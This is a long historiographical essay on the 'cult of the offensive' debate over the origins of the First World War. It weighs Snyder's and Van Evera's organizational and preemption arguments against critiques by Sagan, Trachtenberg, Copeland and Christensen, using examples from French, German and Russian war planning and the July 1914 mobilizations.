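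The two sides clashed in 1911, when General Victor-Constant Michel, whom the Radicals had appointed commander-in-chief, proposed a defensive line along the Belgian border that relied on reservists. His rivals used Grandmaison's ideas against him and got him removed. Joffre replaced him and won the return of three-year service in 1913. His Plan XVII sent the army to attack in Alsace-Lorraine, Luxembourg and southern Belgium. The Germans came through the region Michel had wanted to guard.

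Douglas Porch, a historian of the French army, had already disputed a similar account. According to History Today's *The March To The Marne*, a review of his book, he denied that a professional army, resentful after the Dreyfus affair, had imposed the all-out offensive on a country that would otherwise have relied on reservists. Esperne (2023), in *An Institutional Battle*, a Northwestern undergraduate thesis, instead groups Porch with Snyder because both trace the doctrine to politics. The two descriptions of Porch can be reconciled if political quarrels damaged the army without any one faction dictating its doctrine, but Snyder would still have to give up the deliberate part of his explanation. Esperne also cites Jonathan House, who considered Plan XVII reasonable for its time because most of Europe expected a short war of large offensives. If House is right, French generals could have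 planned an attack without any resentment over Dreyfus.

### German planners and the necessary victory

In Germany the army had no comparable fight with the government, because the government hardly took part in war planning. Schlieffen became chief of staff in 1891 because he was next in line. His predecessor had lost the post after criticizing the Kaiser's decisions in a war game, and Snyder says the civilians who approved the succession had not read Schlieffen's plans. Snyder cites this as evidence against historians who trace the war plan to the ambitions of German politicians.

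Schlieffen and Moltke both knew what was wrong with the plan to beat France first. They lacked troops, and supplies would be hard to move. The Russians might attack before Paris fell, the French could shift men by rail to meet the German right wing, and the march through Belgium could bring in new enemies. Snyder finds these worries in the earlier drafts. In the later ones they disappear, although nobody had solved them. (Terence Holmes, another historian of the plan, argues that Schlieffen meant the all-out attack only for a war against France alone.)

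Snyder titles his chapter on this "The 'Necessary' Is Possible". German planners reasoned roughly that Germany could not win a long war on two fronts, so it had to win a short one, which required defeating France rapidly. They concluded that the best available plan for doing so had to be good enough. That conclusion does not follow, because a country can need a quick victory and have no way to get one.

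In 1890 the elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870 and was the uncle of the Moltke of 1914, proposed dividing the German army equally between the two fronts and standing on the defensive. By then he thought defense had the advantage in combat. After 1891 the staff would not consider the idea. Snyder's strongest evidence against the staff is its treatment of war games. Austria-Hungary complained that Germany would give it too little help against Russia, so in 1912 the staff tested a plan to send the main German force east. In the game, the French overran the troops left behind in Alsace-Lorraine. But the staff had added Belgian and Dutch forces to the French side and cut the German defenders to an unrealistically small number. Games from around 1900 had shown that even a small German force could hold off a French attack.

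The German planners seem to have known enough about defense to worry, and then to have argued themselves out of it. If they had simply believed that attackers win, they would have had no need to rig a war game.

### Russia's two offensives

After its defeat by Japan, Russia at first planned to fight defensively, but it turned to the offensive between 1910 and 1912. By then its army was recovering, and its planners knew that Germany would send most of its troops against France. Snyder accepts that attacking either Germany or Austria-Hungary would have made military sense, but Russia planned to attack both and assigned too few men to each attack.

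General Yuri Danilov of the Russian general staff wanted to attack Germany, while General Mikhail Alekseev, who was responsible for the Austrian front, wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Most field commanders backed Alekseev, partly because his troops would advance over flat ground, while Danilov's would face difficult terrain and a well-defended enemy in East Prussia. The general staff backed Danilov, as did General Yakov Zhilinsky, who had made the arrangements with Joffre. Danilov and Alekseev both had strong political connections, and no civilian had the authority to choose between them, so the army adopted both plans.

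Danilov was an unusual advocate of the offensive because he had little faith in Russian troops. In 1910 he planned a purely defensive war, but by 1913 he wanted to invade East Prussia. He feared that Germany would defeat France and then turn on Russia, and that Russia could not survive alone. Snyder thinks the same fear led him to split the invading force into two pincers, a risky maneuver that ended in defeat in August 1914. Alekseev was more confident, so an army could evidently arrive at an offensive plan through either confidence or pessimism. In Danilov's case, pessimism had the effect that Van Evera attributes to overconfidence.

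### Does organizational interest explain the timing?

The three cases look less alike when their dates and circumstances stand side by side.

| | Earlier plan | Turn to attack | Civilian control | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Defend on both fronts (1890) | From 1891 | Weak before and after | New chief of staff; stronger Russian defenses in Poland |
| France | Mixed defense and counterattack | 1911 | Trust broken after Dreyfus | Crisis with Germany over Morocco |
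| Russia | Defend (1910) | By 1912 | Nobody to settle disputes between generals | Army recovering; Germany expected to attack France first |

France is the best case for Snyder's argument, because the same army made different plans before and after its relations with the government broke down. Even there, the argument fits imperfectly. André's reforms came several years before 1911, and in that year Germany frightened the French public by sending a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco. That crisis would have helped a general who wanted to attack, regardless of the Dreyfus affair.

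Weak civilian control explains the timing less well in Germany. Civilians had little say over war plans under the elder Moltke too, yet he ended his career planning to defend. The difference after 1891 was that Schlieffen was in charge. Snyder replies that Moltke had taught the staff to favor short preventive wars while remaining flexible himself, and that Schlieffen turned this preference into a fixed system. That may be true, but it attributes much of the change to habits of thought and one man's character. In Russia the lack of a civilian arbiter explains why there were two offensives, but it does less to explain why Russia planned to attack at all, since its recovery and the German threat to France were reasons enough.

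British and Belgian officers also praised attack, though neither country had been through any of these three histories. Snyder argues that general staffs read the same books and copied armies they respected, and Van Evera notes that the Belgian enthusiasts had picked up French ideas. This is plausible, but it weakens the rest of the theory, because the doctrine could then have spread from Germany or France to countries where civilian control was sound.

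Van Evera's ranking of countries by militarism does not solve the problem. He finds full-blown militarism only in imperial Germany and Japan and a low-grade kind in France and Russia, yet the French army talked about attack more extravagantly than any other.

Civilian control seems to have affected how far an army could act on its preference for attack. Both Joffre and Schlieffen wanted to be free to enter Belgium. The French government refused to let Joffre go in first, and when war came, French troops entered only after the Germans had invaded. In Berlin, Bülow deferred to Schlieffen as soon as he learned of his plan, and Jagow later dropped the subject after Moltke sent him a memorandum. Snyder adds that the German civilians could have objected, but found the prospect of a quick and decisive war attractive.

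## How belief in attack may have caused the war

To link belief in attack to the war, Van Evera has to show that this belief led governments to take certain steps in July 1914, and that those steps led to war. He starts from a general theory, built largely on Jervis's, and then follows the mobilizations almost hour by hour.

### Five effects of a strong offense

Van Evera lists five dangers that grow when attackers have the advantage. A government that mistakenly believes they have it will behave the same way, so these dangers can apply to 1914 even if defense was stronger.

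1. States follow more aggressive policies. Conquest costs less, so it is more tempting, and a state that feels exposed wants better frontiers, more resources and closer allies. Tight alliances then help local quarrels spread.
2. Moving first brings a larger advantage, because a small lead in troops lets an army take more ground.
3. Windows open wider. A modest shift in relative strength can now decide who could conquer whom, so a declining state has more reason to fight early.
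4. Governments turn to brinkmanship. They push a crisis toward war to win concessions, or they present their rivals with a fait accompli, something already done before anyone can object.
5. Governments keep more secrets, because an enemy who learns of a plan can do more damage with the knowledge.

The evidence for aggressive policy comes mostly from Germany. Bethmann Hollweg wondered aloud whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. But German leaders did not always believe their warnings. In 1910 Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, the foreign secretary, admitted that no other power would start a war unless Germany did. Van Evera answers that the German public believed in the danger, and that this let leaders pursue expansion, whatever their reasons.

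Germany and Austria-Hungary also relied on the fait accompli. The ultimatum of 23 July and the declaration of war on 28 July each presented the other powers with something already done, and the two governments hoped to follow them with a rapid conquest of Serbia. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, uses the controversial diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's personal assistant, to describe the chancellor's policy as a "calculated risk", in which he would back a local war against Serbia and accept the danger of a continental one in the hope of splitting the Entente. Van Evera argues that Germans thought the risk worth taking because they believed they needed a larger sphere of influence to be safe. Similar fears made the Russians less willing to give way. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, warned the tsar that Bulgaria would fall after Serbia, and that Russia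 would then face its enemy on the Black Sea.

By seeking surprise, Germany also deprived itself of a British warning. On 6 July Arthur Nicolson, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, remarked that Britain had no very urgent question to deal with in the rest of Europe. His government did not realize there was a crisis until 23 July, which left it less than two weeks to choose a policy and tell Germany. Historians often blame Grey for failing to threaten war in time, but Van Evera blames German secrecy as much as British indecision.

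Governments bluff for many reasons, though, and Austrian leaders had wanted to fight Serbia for years, so it is hard to say how much of this diplomacy came from a belief in attack. The argument about preemption is easier to check because its claims are about days and hours.

### What a day's delay seemed to cost

Van Evera argues that whether the war was preemptive depends on why governments took five steps: Russia's preliminary measures of 25 and 26 July, its partial mobilization of 29 July, its full mobilization of 30 July, France's preliminary measures in the same days, and the German attack on Liège. The people involved left little direct testimony about their motives, so he infers them from what leaders said about delay, whether they thought they could prepare in secret, and whether they tried to.

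Leaders worried about delays of days, and sometimes of hours. On 29 July Joffre told the French cabinet that once German preparations began, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, feared that the Russians would strike his army while it was assembling in Galicia, the Austrian province on the Russian border. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, said that Russia might lose before it could draw its sword. Bethmann Hollweg thought that if Germany fell behind, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at Russia's mercy.

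Van Evera points out that fears of a late start make sense only if the offense is strong. Germany could lose whole provinces by starting late only if Russian troops could advance quickly against German defenders.

The speakers also had reasons to exaggerate the danger of waiting. Joffre was trying to get reservists from a cabinet that hesitated to call them up, and Yanushkevich wanted a mobilization order from Sazonov. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed to feel that Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary because it would still finish first. Van Evera reports this in a footnote and adds that Falkenhayn favored preemption at other times, but it shows that a senior German soldier could look at the same timetables and see no emergency.

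### How long a secret lasted

A state that can see its rival's preparations at once and match them has no reason to move first out of fear of delay. Van Evera therefore includes secrecy among his three factors in the incentive to preempt, along with the change in the ratio of forces and the value of the ground at stake.

During the Balkan crisis of 1912, Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing, and the Russian army command did not want to be caught again. Sazonov wrote in his memoirs that Germany could call up many of its reservists quietly with personal notices. He also seems to have thought that Russia could hide its own mobilization. On the morning Russia's mobilization began, the German ambassador astonished officials at the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters that announced it.

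French fears were based on worse information. Jules Cambon, the ambassador in Berlin, sent a dispatch dated 21 July about German preparations, but for some reason it reached Paris only on the 28th. Joffre concluded that the Germans had been preparing for at least seven days without the French noticing, and that their mobilization might be almost complete.

In fact, no government could hide its preparations for a week. By Van Evera's count, governments detected signs of most secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within one or two days. In the best-documented case, Russia ordered full mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Rumors reached Berlin late that night, and reliable confirmation came at 11:45 the next morning. Germany ordered its own preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m., 19 hours after the Russian order.

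He estimates that a state could gain at most about two to four days by moving first. This is about twice the response time, presumably because a state that moves before its rival gains a day or two and also avoids falling a day or two behind.

Suppose two equal armies each need fourteen days to mobilize, with men arriving at an even rate. If one army starts two days before the other, then on its tenth day it has five men in place for every four on the other side. If it starts two days late, the other side has that advantage instead. The advantage disappears a few days later, once both armies are fully mobilized.

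Whether a five-to-four advantage matters depends on what an attacker can do with it. Joffre's figure implies that a swing of two to four days amounted to 20 to 48 miles of ground. Losing that much would have hurt France badly, as the German advance of 1914 did, but it falls well short of the "irreparable state of inferiority" that Joffre warned of on 1 August. The belief in attack may have turned the prospect of a real but limited loss into a fear of losing the war.

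### The five steps compared

| Step | Open or secret | Possible preemptive motive | When the other side knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian preliminary measures, 25–26 July | Secret | Fear of falling behind Austria-Hungary and Germany | First reports on 26 July; Berlin sure by the afternoon of 27 July |
| French preliminary measures, from 25 July | Secret | Fear that Germany had already started | About two days later |
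| Russian partial mobilization, 29 July | Announced | Fear of Austrian preparations in Galicia | In advance |
| Russian full mobilization, 30 July | Secret | Fear that Germany would complete its preparations unseen | Within 18 hours |
| German attack on Liège | Secret | Need to arrive before Belgium organized a defense | Belgium was not ready |

Van Evera treats the secrecy of four of these steps as a sign that governments wanted a head start. Secrecy is some evidence of that, but governments also hide military measures to avoid provoking anyone. According to the Russian foreign ministry's record, Russia mobilized without an announcement because Sazonov did not want to make relations with Germany worse.

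The partial mobilization fits the theory least well, because Russia announced it on 28 July, a day before ordering it, which a state seeking surprise would not do. The announcement was partly meant to show Austria-Hungary that Russia would fight if Austrian troops invaded Serbia.

That announcement may also have mattered more than the secret order that followed. Van Evera writes that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the full one. He uses this to show that historians have made too much of Russia's inflexible railway plans. But if Germany had already decided, then the full mobilization, his best example of a government rushing to move first, gained Russia a few hours and changed little else.

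His verdict that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure" is therefore fair. The fear of falling behind helps explain why France and Russia began to prepare as early as they did, but it explains much less about why Germany was willing to fight.

### Liège

The attack on Liège is the clearest example of a real first-move advantage in 1914, because all three factors were present. German troops could reach the city before Belgium expected them, a weak garrison was much easier to beat than a prepared one, and the railway junction was far more valuable than the land it occupied. Moltke wanted to attack before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts. The operation took longer than he had hoped, but the Belgians had not properly organized the defense when the Germans arrived, and the city fell in time for the advance into France.

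The plan did harm before any soldier crossed the border because the army kept it secret from Bethmann Hollweg, from Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the navy office, and perhaps even from the Kaiser. German diplomats had several chances during the crisis to explain that their country could not mobilize without attacking, but they did not take them. Van Evera can only guess that soldiers kept the plan from civilians to protect the surprise, and that the civilians could not pass on a warning they did not fully understand. Without that warning, British leaders spent the last days of July on proposals that assumed they could still negotiate after the armies mobilized.

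Liège was valuable only to an army planning to invade France through Belgium. The elder Moltke's defensive plan would have given Germany no reason to hurry there. Van Evera concludes that the advantage of moving first was real, but that it came from planners' earlier false belief that only a quick victory over France could save Germany.

German planners were in a hurry not only because of Liège but also because they thought every week of waiting helped their more numerous enemies. Jagow said on 4 August that Germany had to act before Russia had time to mobilize. That argument did not depend on Belgium's railways. It also shows why Germany's preemptive and preventive motives are hard to separate. Keir Lieber denies that preemption drove German leaders at all.

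### Fear of Russia in 1917

Germans who did not care about a two-day lead could still want war in 1914 because they feared what Russia could do by 1917. In 1913 and 1914 Russia adopted its Great Program, which was to enlarge the peacetime army by 40 percent and the officer corps by 29 percent over four years. Russia was also building railways in Poland that would serve an army on the German frontier.

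This alarmed German leaders. A week before Sarajevo, the Kaiser reportedly wondered whether attacking would be better than waiting, since he thought the railways were preparations for a war in 1916. On 18 July, Jagow told one of his ambassadors that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a fight if one came. During the war, Bethmann Hollweg conceded that it had been preventive "in a certain sense". He said the military had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

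This fear depends on a belief in attack. Suppose that Germany and Russia start with equal forces on their common frontier and that Russia's then grow by 40 percent. Russia could now defeat Germany if an attacker needs only 20 percent more men than the defender, but not if it needs three times as many. The proposed remedy of fighting early also depends on this belief, because it would help only if German armies could win decisively. Van Evera adds that the belief had helped to create the danger. Germany enlarged its army after 1912 to make itself safer, and Russia and France responded with the larger expansions that alarmed the Germans in 1914.

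This half of his case is stronger because the documents are more explicit than those on preemption and come from the people who had to decide on 5 July whether to support Austria-Hungary. Historians disagree, however, about how far back the wish for war went. At a meeting on 8 December 1912, which historians call the "war council", Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and should come "the sooner the better". *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a collection of comments by historians, quotes the diary of an admiral who was there. He complained that Moltke had not drawn the logical conclusion, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum that would start a war with Germany in the right. One contributor argues that the same leaders carried out such a plan in 1914.

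Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, debate evidence of this kind. The German historian Fritz Fischer had claimed that after the council Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg adopted a pro-war policy and wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. Marc Trachtenberg checked the memorandum Fischer cited and found that the chancellor had called the army's and navy's new proposals entirely unfeasible at first glance, and had insisted that neither service stir up the press to promote them. Stephen Schuker, replying to Trachtenberg, defends most of Fischer's readings. The dispute affects Van Evera's argument because he takes many of his German quotations from Fischer's books. The quotations may be accurate, but a general's advice in 1912 was not yet government policy, and the war began nearly twenty months later.

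German fears also rested on an assumption about what Russia wanted. Jervis writes in his introduction to the exchange that, to a scholar of international relations, German worries about a rearmed Russia do not look unreasonable. Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. A planner who understood the offense-defense balance would know what a larger Russian army could do, but would still have to judge whether Russia would use it. Even a German who fully understood how trenches favored the defender might have expected Russia to outlast Germany in a long war, or to get its way in the Balkans without fighting.

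Talk of preventive war in Germany gave Russia a reason to hurry. Russian intelligence officers reported that public lectures were accustoming Germans to the idea of an inevitable war. Yanushkevich later explained that Russia knew Germany was longing to fight before the Great Program was complete. A partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary would therefore have left Russia open to disaster on the German frontier. His officers also had no plan for one and warned that improvising it would disrupt the trains they needed for a full mobilization. In Van Evera's reading, Russia mobilized to preempt a German preventive attack, so each government was responding to a danger that the other's fear had made more likely.

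### A Europe that trusted its defenses

To support the stronger version of his thesis, Van Evera imagines the same crisis with leaders who knew how strong defense was. Germany would let Russia finish its military program, confident that it could hold off a larger army. No government would feel it had to mobilize first, so the others would have time to respond. If the armies did mobilize, they would hurry to their own trenches instead of crossing the frontier, and Russia could mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone.

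Defensive plans would also have given diplomats another option. Grey later wrote that he could not ask Russia to hold back, because he knew the Russians would answer that Germany was readier for war and that delay was a tremendous risk. Since all of Russia's plans were for attack, he could only ask it to remain unprepared or accept preparations that Germany would find threatening.

The scenario is persuasive about how the war spread, but less so about how the crisis began. Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia did not depend on beliefs about offense and defense, and its leaders might have attacked a small neighbor even if they had thought defense was generally strong. But Germany would have had less reason to encourage them if it had not feared for its own future, and without German support Austria-Hungary would have had to consider the risk of war with Russia more carefully.

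Van Evera says that his conclusion holds whatever historians decide about German aims. If Germany wanted to dominate Europe, the belief in attack made this look possible, and if it mainly wanted security, the belief made everyone's precautions dangerous. This breadth helps his argument but also makes it harder to test, because he can give the cult a role whatever historians find in the archives. A stricter test is whether some decision would have gone the other way without the cult, and the most important decision is the blank check of 5 July. Van Evera can argue that fear of Russian growth influenced that decision, but not that the race to mobilize did, because it had not begun.

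### Did leaders know what mobilization meant?

In parts of Van Evera's account, leaders did not understand what they were doing. He says Russia mobilized without fully realizing that this meant war with Germany, and Britain went along for the same reason. He draws on the Italian historian Luigi Albertini, who thought European statesmen saw mobilization as an expensive precaution that need not lead to fighting.

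Trachtenberg doubts this. In his view, the Germans were reacting to Russian moves more than Fischer allowed, and the Russians and French were deceitful about what they were doing, which shows that they knew the risks. He also rejects the idea that military timetables cut short diplomacy that would otherwise have succeeded. He argues that the continental governments gave surprisingly little thought to what a settlement might look like. Neither Russia nor France worked out a way to punish Serbia that would have left it independent.

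He adds a point from bargaining theory. When two states would both lose from a war, the danger of war makes them compromise, so a government may wait until the danger is acute before it offers anything. Germany's late interest in a political solution would then be normal in a hard negotiation, not proof that it had wanted war all along. For the same reason, a state may mobilize to frighten its opponent into giving way.

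Van Evera's own evidence partly supports this. On 29 July Jagow told the Russians that if they mobilized against Austria-Hungary, Germany would have to mobilize too. Yanushkevich opposed a partial mobilization because he expected war with Germany, so men like these were not stumbling into war. But other German statements had encouraged Russia to think that a partial mobilization would be safe, and Albertini thought Sazonov did not understand that a German mobilization meant an immediate attack. Sazonov could therefore have known that mobilizing was dangerous without knowing that it left no time to talk.

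If leaders did understand the danger, that weakens the idea of an accidental war more than the argument about preemption. A minister who is sure that war is coming and thinks a late start would be ruinous has strong reason to mobilize even when he knows the danger. Bargaining explains Russia's open partial mobilization well, since a threat has to be visible to work, but it does not explain why Russia tried to hide its full mobilization. By hiding it, Russia was trying to gain time, avoid blame, or both.

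Dale Copeland, also replying to Trachtenberg in the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, thinks the order of the mobilizations is a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, because this might be its last good chance to fight before Russia became too strong. France and Russia preferred peace and mobilized only when they saw war coming within days. Schuker largely agrees. On this view, Germany delayed at the end of July mostly to put the blame on Russia, and Bethmann Hollweg did say on 27 July that Germany must appear to have been forced into war.

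If Copeland is right, preemption explains little about why the war happened, and the preventive motive explains a great deal. If Trachtenberg is right, leaders on both sides thought in preventive terms. His view also has some support, since on 29 July the French president, Raymond Poincaré, reportedly said that it would be a great pity to avoid war, because France would never find better conditions. Under either reading, leaders' fear that their position would worsen over the coming years did more to cause the war than fear of an imminent attack.

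### The crises that did not become wars

European armies believed in attack before July 1914, yet earlier crises had passed without a general war. The historian William Mulligan, in *First World War*, asks why the war did not come much sooner if the international system was so militarized. The great powers had been at peace with one another for 44 years. Jack Levy, writing for Cambridge University Press, calls the war improbable in one important sense, because wars between the leading powers had been growing rarer.

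Not all of those 44 years count against Van Evera. France and Russia turned to the offensive only in the last few, so for most of the long peace at least some armies planned to defend. The last few crises are a fairer comparison, but they still pose a problem for his argument. In 1912 Austria-Hungary got the kind of secret head start in Galicia that Russian leaders dreaded two years later. Russia did not find out in time, yet no general war followed.

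Van Evera's partial answer is that German leaders courted war only when they thought a window was open. In 1912 Bülow explained why the Agadir crisis of 1911 had been a bad occasion for war. The war would have begun with Britain, he said, and Germany would have had to attack a passive France, so Austria-Hungary would have had no obligation to join. In 1914 the quarrel was Austria-Hungary's own, and Bethmann Hollweg remarked on 8 July that Germany had a chance of winning if it fought for Austria-Hungary rather than Austria-Hungary for Germany. German leaders also hoped that Britain would stay out of a war that began in the Balkans, and by then they were worried about the Russian program.

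In 1912 the French general staff also judged that a general war arising from the Balkans would favor its own side, the Entente, because Serbia would tie down Austrian troops. Both alliances could therefore see the same crisis as a good time to fight.

These differences explain the timing of the war better than the belief in attack does, since that belief had changed little since 1912. The belief could still have been a cause, because if Germans had thought defense was strong, neither a favorable crisis nor a growing Russian army would have given them much reason for war. But if so, it led to war only in combination with a particular quarrel, a reliable ally and a date by which Germany expected to be too weak, and at least one of these was missing in the earlier crises.

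## Sagan's objection: attacks were planned to protect allies

In 1914 Russia had Serbia to protect, France had Russia, and Germany had Austria-Hungary. Scott Sagan argued in *International Security* in 1986 that these commitments explain the offensive war plans better than a cult of the offensive does. According to Knowledge Should Be Free's *1914 Revisited* (2021), a reader's summary of his article, Sagan accepts much of Van Evera's account, including that the plans were offensive and put politicians under pressure to order attacks before diplomats had finished. But he denies that the plans are evidence of a mistake about warfare.

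### Attacking in order to defend

Sagan assumes that governments choose military doctrines to serve political aims. A state that wants its neighbor's land needs an army that can attack. So does a state that wants no land but has promised to protect an ally on the far side of its enemy. French troops in trenches along their own frontier might keep the Germans out of France, but they could do little for Russia. To help Russia, France had to threaten Germany enough to keep part of the German army in the west. Likewise, Russia had to be able to attack Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, and Germany had to be able to attack Russia to protect Austria-Hungary.

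If Sagan is right, a government could have fully understood trench warfare and still have told its generals to plan an attack. The offensives of August 1914 would then be weak evidence that leaders overrated attack.

Sagan does not deny Snyder's claim that armies gain money, independence and prestige from offensive plans, but he argues that Snyder leaves out the political reasons for those plans. The two explanations are compatible and hard to tell apart, because a general who liked attacking and a minister who wanted to save Russia would have approved the same plan.

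### How close Germany came

Sagan also thinks that critics exaggerate how hopeless the offensives were. In his view, the ratio of forces an attacker needs to win a particular battle changes over time, but no period simply favors attack or defense. By 1914 that ratio had risen, but attackers could still take defended positions. He accepts that France's Plan XVII was likely to fail, but thinks the Schlieffen Plan, which avoided the French fortresses, came close to succeeding. He blames its failure mainly on Moltke, who diverted troops to defend Alsace-Lorraine.

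Those troops probably would not have won the campaign. The German armies on the Marne were already far from their railways, and more men would have needed more food and ammunition brought along the same roads. Even if Germany had taken Paris, it would still have had to fight Britain and Russia. But a plan that came this close to success was not absurd, and an intelligent officer could have approved it without believing that attackers usually win.

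### If every army could only defend

Sagan agrees with Van Evera that if all the powers had adopted defensive doctrines, they would have had much less incentive to strike first. But defensive doctrines would also have removed the threats that protected weaker allies. Germany and Austria-Hungary might have defeated Serbia and then Russia while France stayed behind its frontier, leaving France to face a stronger Germany.

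If no army could attack, Germany and Austria-Hungary could not have attacked either, and no ally would have needed rescuing. The scenario therefore makes sense only if an army built for defense can still overrun a much weaker neighbor, or if Germany keeps the ability to attack while France gives it up.

An example with invented numbers shows when a protector's ability to attack matters. Germany has 10 units of force, Austria-Hungary 5, Russia 9, France 8 and Serbia 1, and an attacker wins if it outnumbers the defender by more than *r* to 1. If France cannot attack, Germany can send everything east, where it and Austria-Hungary have 15 units against Russia's 9, or 1.67 to 1. If France can attack, Germany has to leave 8/*r* units in the west to hold it off. Similarly, if Russia can attack, Austria-Hungary has to leave 9/*r* units facing it when attacking Serbia without German help.

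| Ratio an attacker needs | Country under attack | Its protector can only defend | Its protector can attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | Russia | Falls (1.67 to 1) | Holds (1.07 to 1) |
| 1.5 to 1 | Serbia | Falls (5 to 1) | Holds (Austria-Hungary can spare nobody) |
| 3 to 1 | Russia | Holds (1.67 to 1) | Holds (1.37 to 1) |
| 3 to 1 | Serbia | Falls (5 to 1) | Holds (2 to 1) |

Serbia needs a protector that can attack, whichever ratio holds, but Russia needs one only if the defender's advantage is small. If an attacker must outnumber the defender three to one, Russia is safe by itself, and a French offensive would not draw off many Germans, because fewer than three units could hold the west. Sagan's argument is therefore strong for small allies, but it works for great powers only if defense was not very strong, and he and Van Evera disagree partly about that.

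The war provides some evidence on whether attacks protected allies. Serbia repelled the Austro-Hungarian invasions of 1914 while Russia was attacking in Galicia. Serbia fell in late 1915, after the Russians had lost Poland and German and Bulgarian troops had joined the attack. The French attacked repeatedly in 1915, but the Germans still had enough men to drive the Russians out of Poland. Russia still fought on for about two more years.

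Van Evera and Sagan imagine almost the same war, in which Germany fights Russia while France stays out. In a passage reprinted in Roads to the Great War, Van Evera argues that a "limited, flexible, east-only plan" would have suited German interests better and might have kept the fighting in Eastern Europe. He thinks this war would have been better than the real one because it would have been smaller, while Sagan thinks it would have been dangerous because Germany might have won. Their disagreement depends mostly on whether Russia could have held out alone. Sagan cites the parallel of 1938 and 1939, when France had a defensive strategy and could not protect its eastern allies from Hitler.

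### Liège, slow Russian trains and British silence

Sagan attributes Europe's instability to particular weaknesses of Germany's opponents rather than to offensive doctrine in general. Russia mobilized slowly, the railway junction at Liège was exposed, and nobody could be sure that Britain would fight. These conditions gave Germany reasons to rush west, and Sagan argues that offensive plans in other circumstances need not be so dangerous.

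This is closer to Van Evera's position than it first appears, since Van Evera also thinks that Liège offered a real first-move advantage. According to Knowledge Should Be Free, Sagan in turn concedes that the offensive plans kept politicians from drawing back once their assumptions had changed, for example when Britain's position became clear on 30 July. So even in Sagan's account the plans did harm, whatever the reasons for adopting them.

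Britain has a larger role in Sagan's explanation than in Van Evera's. Sagan argues that Berlin would probably have held back if Britain had credibly threatened early in the crisis to intervene. Some scholars reply that only wishful thinking could have led German leaders to expect British neutrality, because Britain had supported France in two earlier crises and was bound to uphold Belgian neutrality. Sagan answers that the French and Russians were also unsure what Britain would do, and that Germany received contradictory intelligence on this throughout July.

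An episode from December 1912, when a clear British warning seems to have restrained Germany, supports him. According to the historians' comments published by Cambridge University Press, Berlin learned that Britain could "under no circumstances tolerate the crushing of the French". Grey then told the German ambassador that Russia would fight if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. The Kaiser responded by calling the "war council", which decided to withdraw the support Germany had promised to Vienna.

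But the same episode makes German uncertainty in 1914 harder to excuse, because Berlin had received a warning about just this kind of quarrel a year and a half before Sarajevo. Moltke still urged war at the council, so the warning may only have postponed the war.

A British threat to intervene might have influenced German generals less than German politicians. Sagan says the army had always planned for British entry and hurried its attack so that British troops would have little effect. A general who expects to defeat France in weeks has little to fear from a small army that must first cross the Channel. The belief in a short war may have made Germany harder to deter. If so, Sagan's point about Britain partly depends on the belief that Van Evera blames.

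### Chain gangs and passed bucks

Snyder and Sagan continued the argument in letters in the next issue of *International Security*, under the title "The Origins of Offense and the Consequences of Counterforce". They also debated American nuclear strategy, on which Sagan's 1986 article had drawn the opposite lesson from Van Evera's. Sagan thought that aiming weapons at military targets would make the American promise to defend NATO allies more credible, and that limited strikes might end a nuclear war before it became total. The United States, like France before 1914, had allies that it could not protect just by defending itself.

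Snyder returned to the origins of offensive plans in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), written with the political scientist Thomas Christensen. They agree with Sagan that alliances and offensive plans went together, but argue that belief in the advantage of attacking made the alliances so tight.

Christensen and Snyder begin with a gap in Kenneth Waltz's theory of international politics. Waltz held that states in a world of several great powers can make two opposite errors, but his theory does not predict which one they will make. States may bind themselves so closely to their allies that a reckless one drags the others into war, as in 1914. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging. Or states may hold back and leave others to stop an aggressor, as in the 1930s, which is called buck-passing.

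Christensen and Snyder answer that how a state responds to a threat against an ally depends on whether it believes offense or defense has the advantage. If attack looks strong, the ally could be beaten before help arrives, so the state has to join the fight at once and with full force. If defense looks strong, the state can wait, because the ally can probably hold out alone, and even if the aggressor wins, it will be too exhausted to threaten anyone who waited.

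Russia is the most useful case because it faced a similar choice twice. In March 1910 the Russian military attaché in Berlin told his French colleague that Russia should attack only after it had finished mobilizing, about two weeks after France. His colleague replied that the two armies should strike when they could have the greatest effect together. From about 1911 Russian planners came to agree. They expected the French and German offensives to produce a quick decision, and they feared that a beaten France would make a separate peace and leave Russia to fight alone.

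Some Russians still wanted to wait while Germany wore itself out in France, but in August 1914 the Russian army invaded East Prussia before it had fully mobilized or assembled its supply trains. The Germans moved two army corps from the west to meet the invasion, which may have helped the French a little on the Marne. Russia lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

Stalin did the opposite in 1939. He too could expect Germany to fight France before Russia, but he left the French to face Germany without him because he thought they and the British could hold out for a long time. When France collapsed the next year, Khrushchev recalled, Stalin asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Christensen and Snyder think he would probably have attacked at once if he had known that Germany could conquer France in a month. Nobody can check that guess. Stalin also had other reasons to distrust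 the West, though Christensen and Snyder point out that republican France and tsarist Russia had been unlikely partners too.

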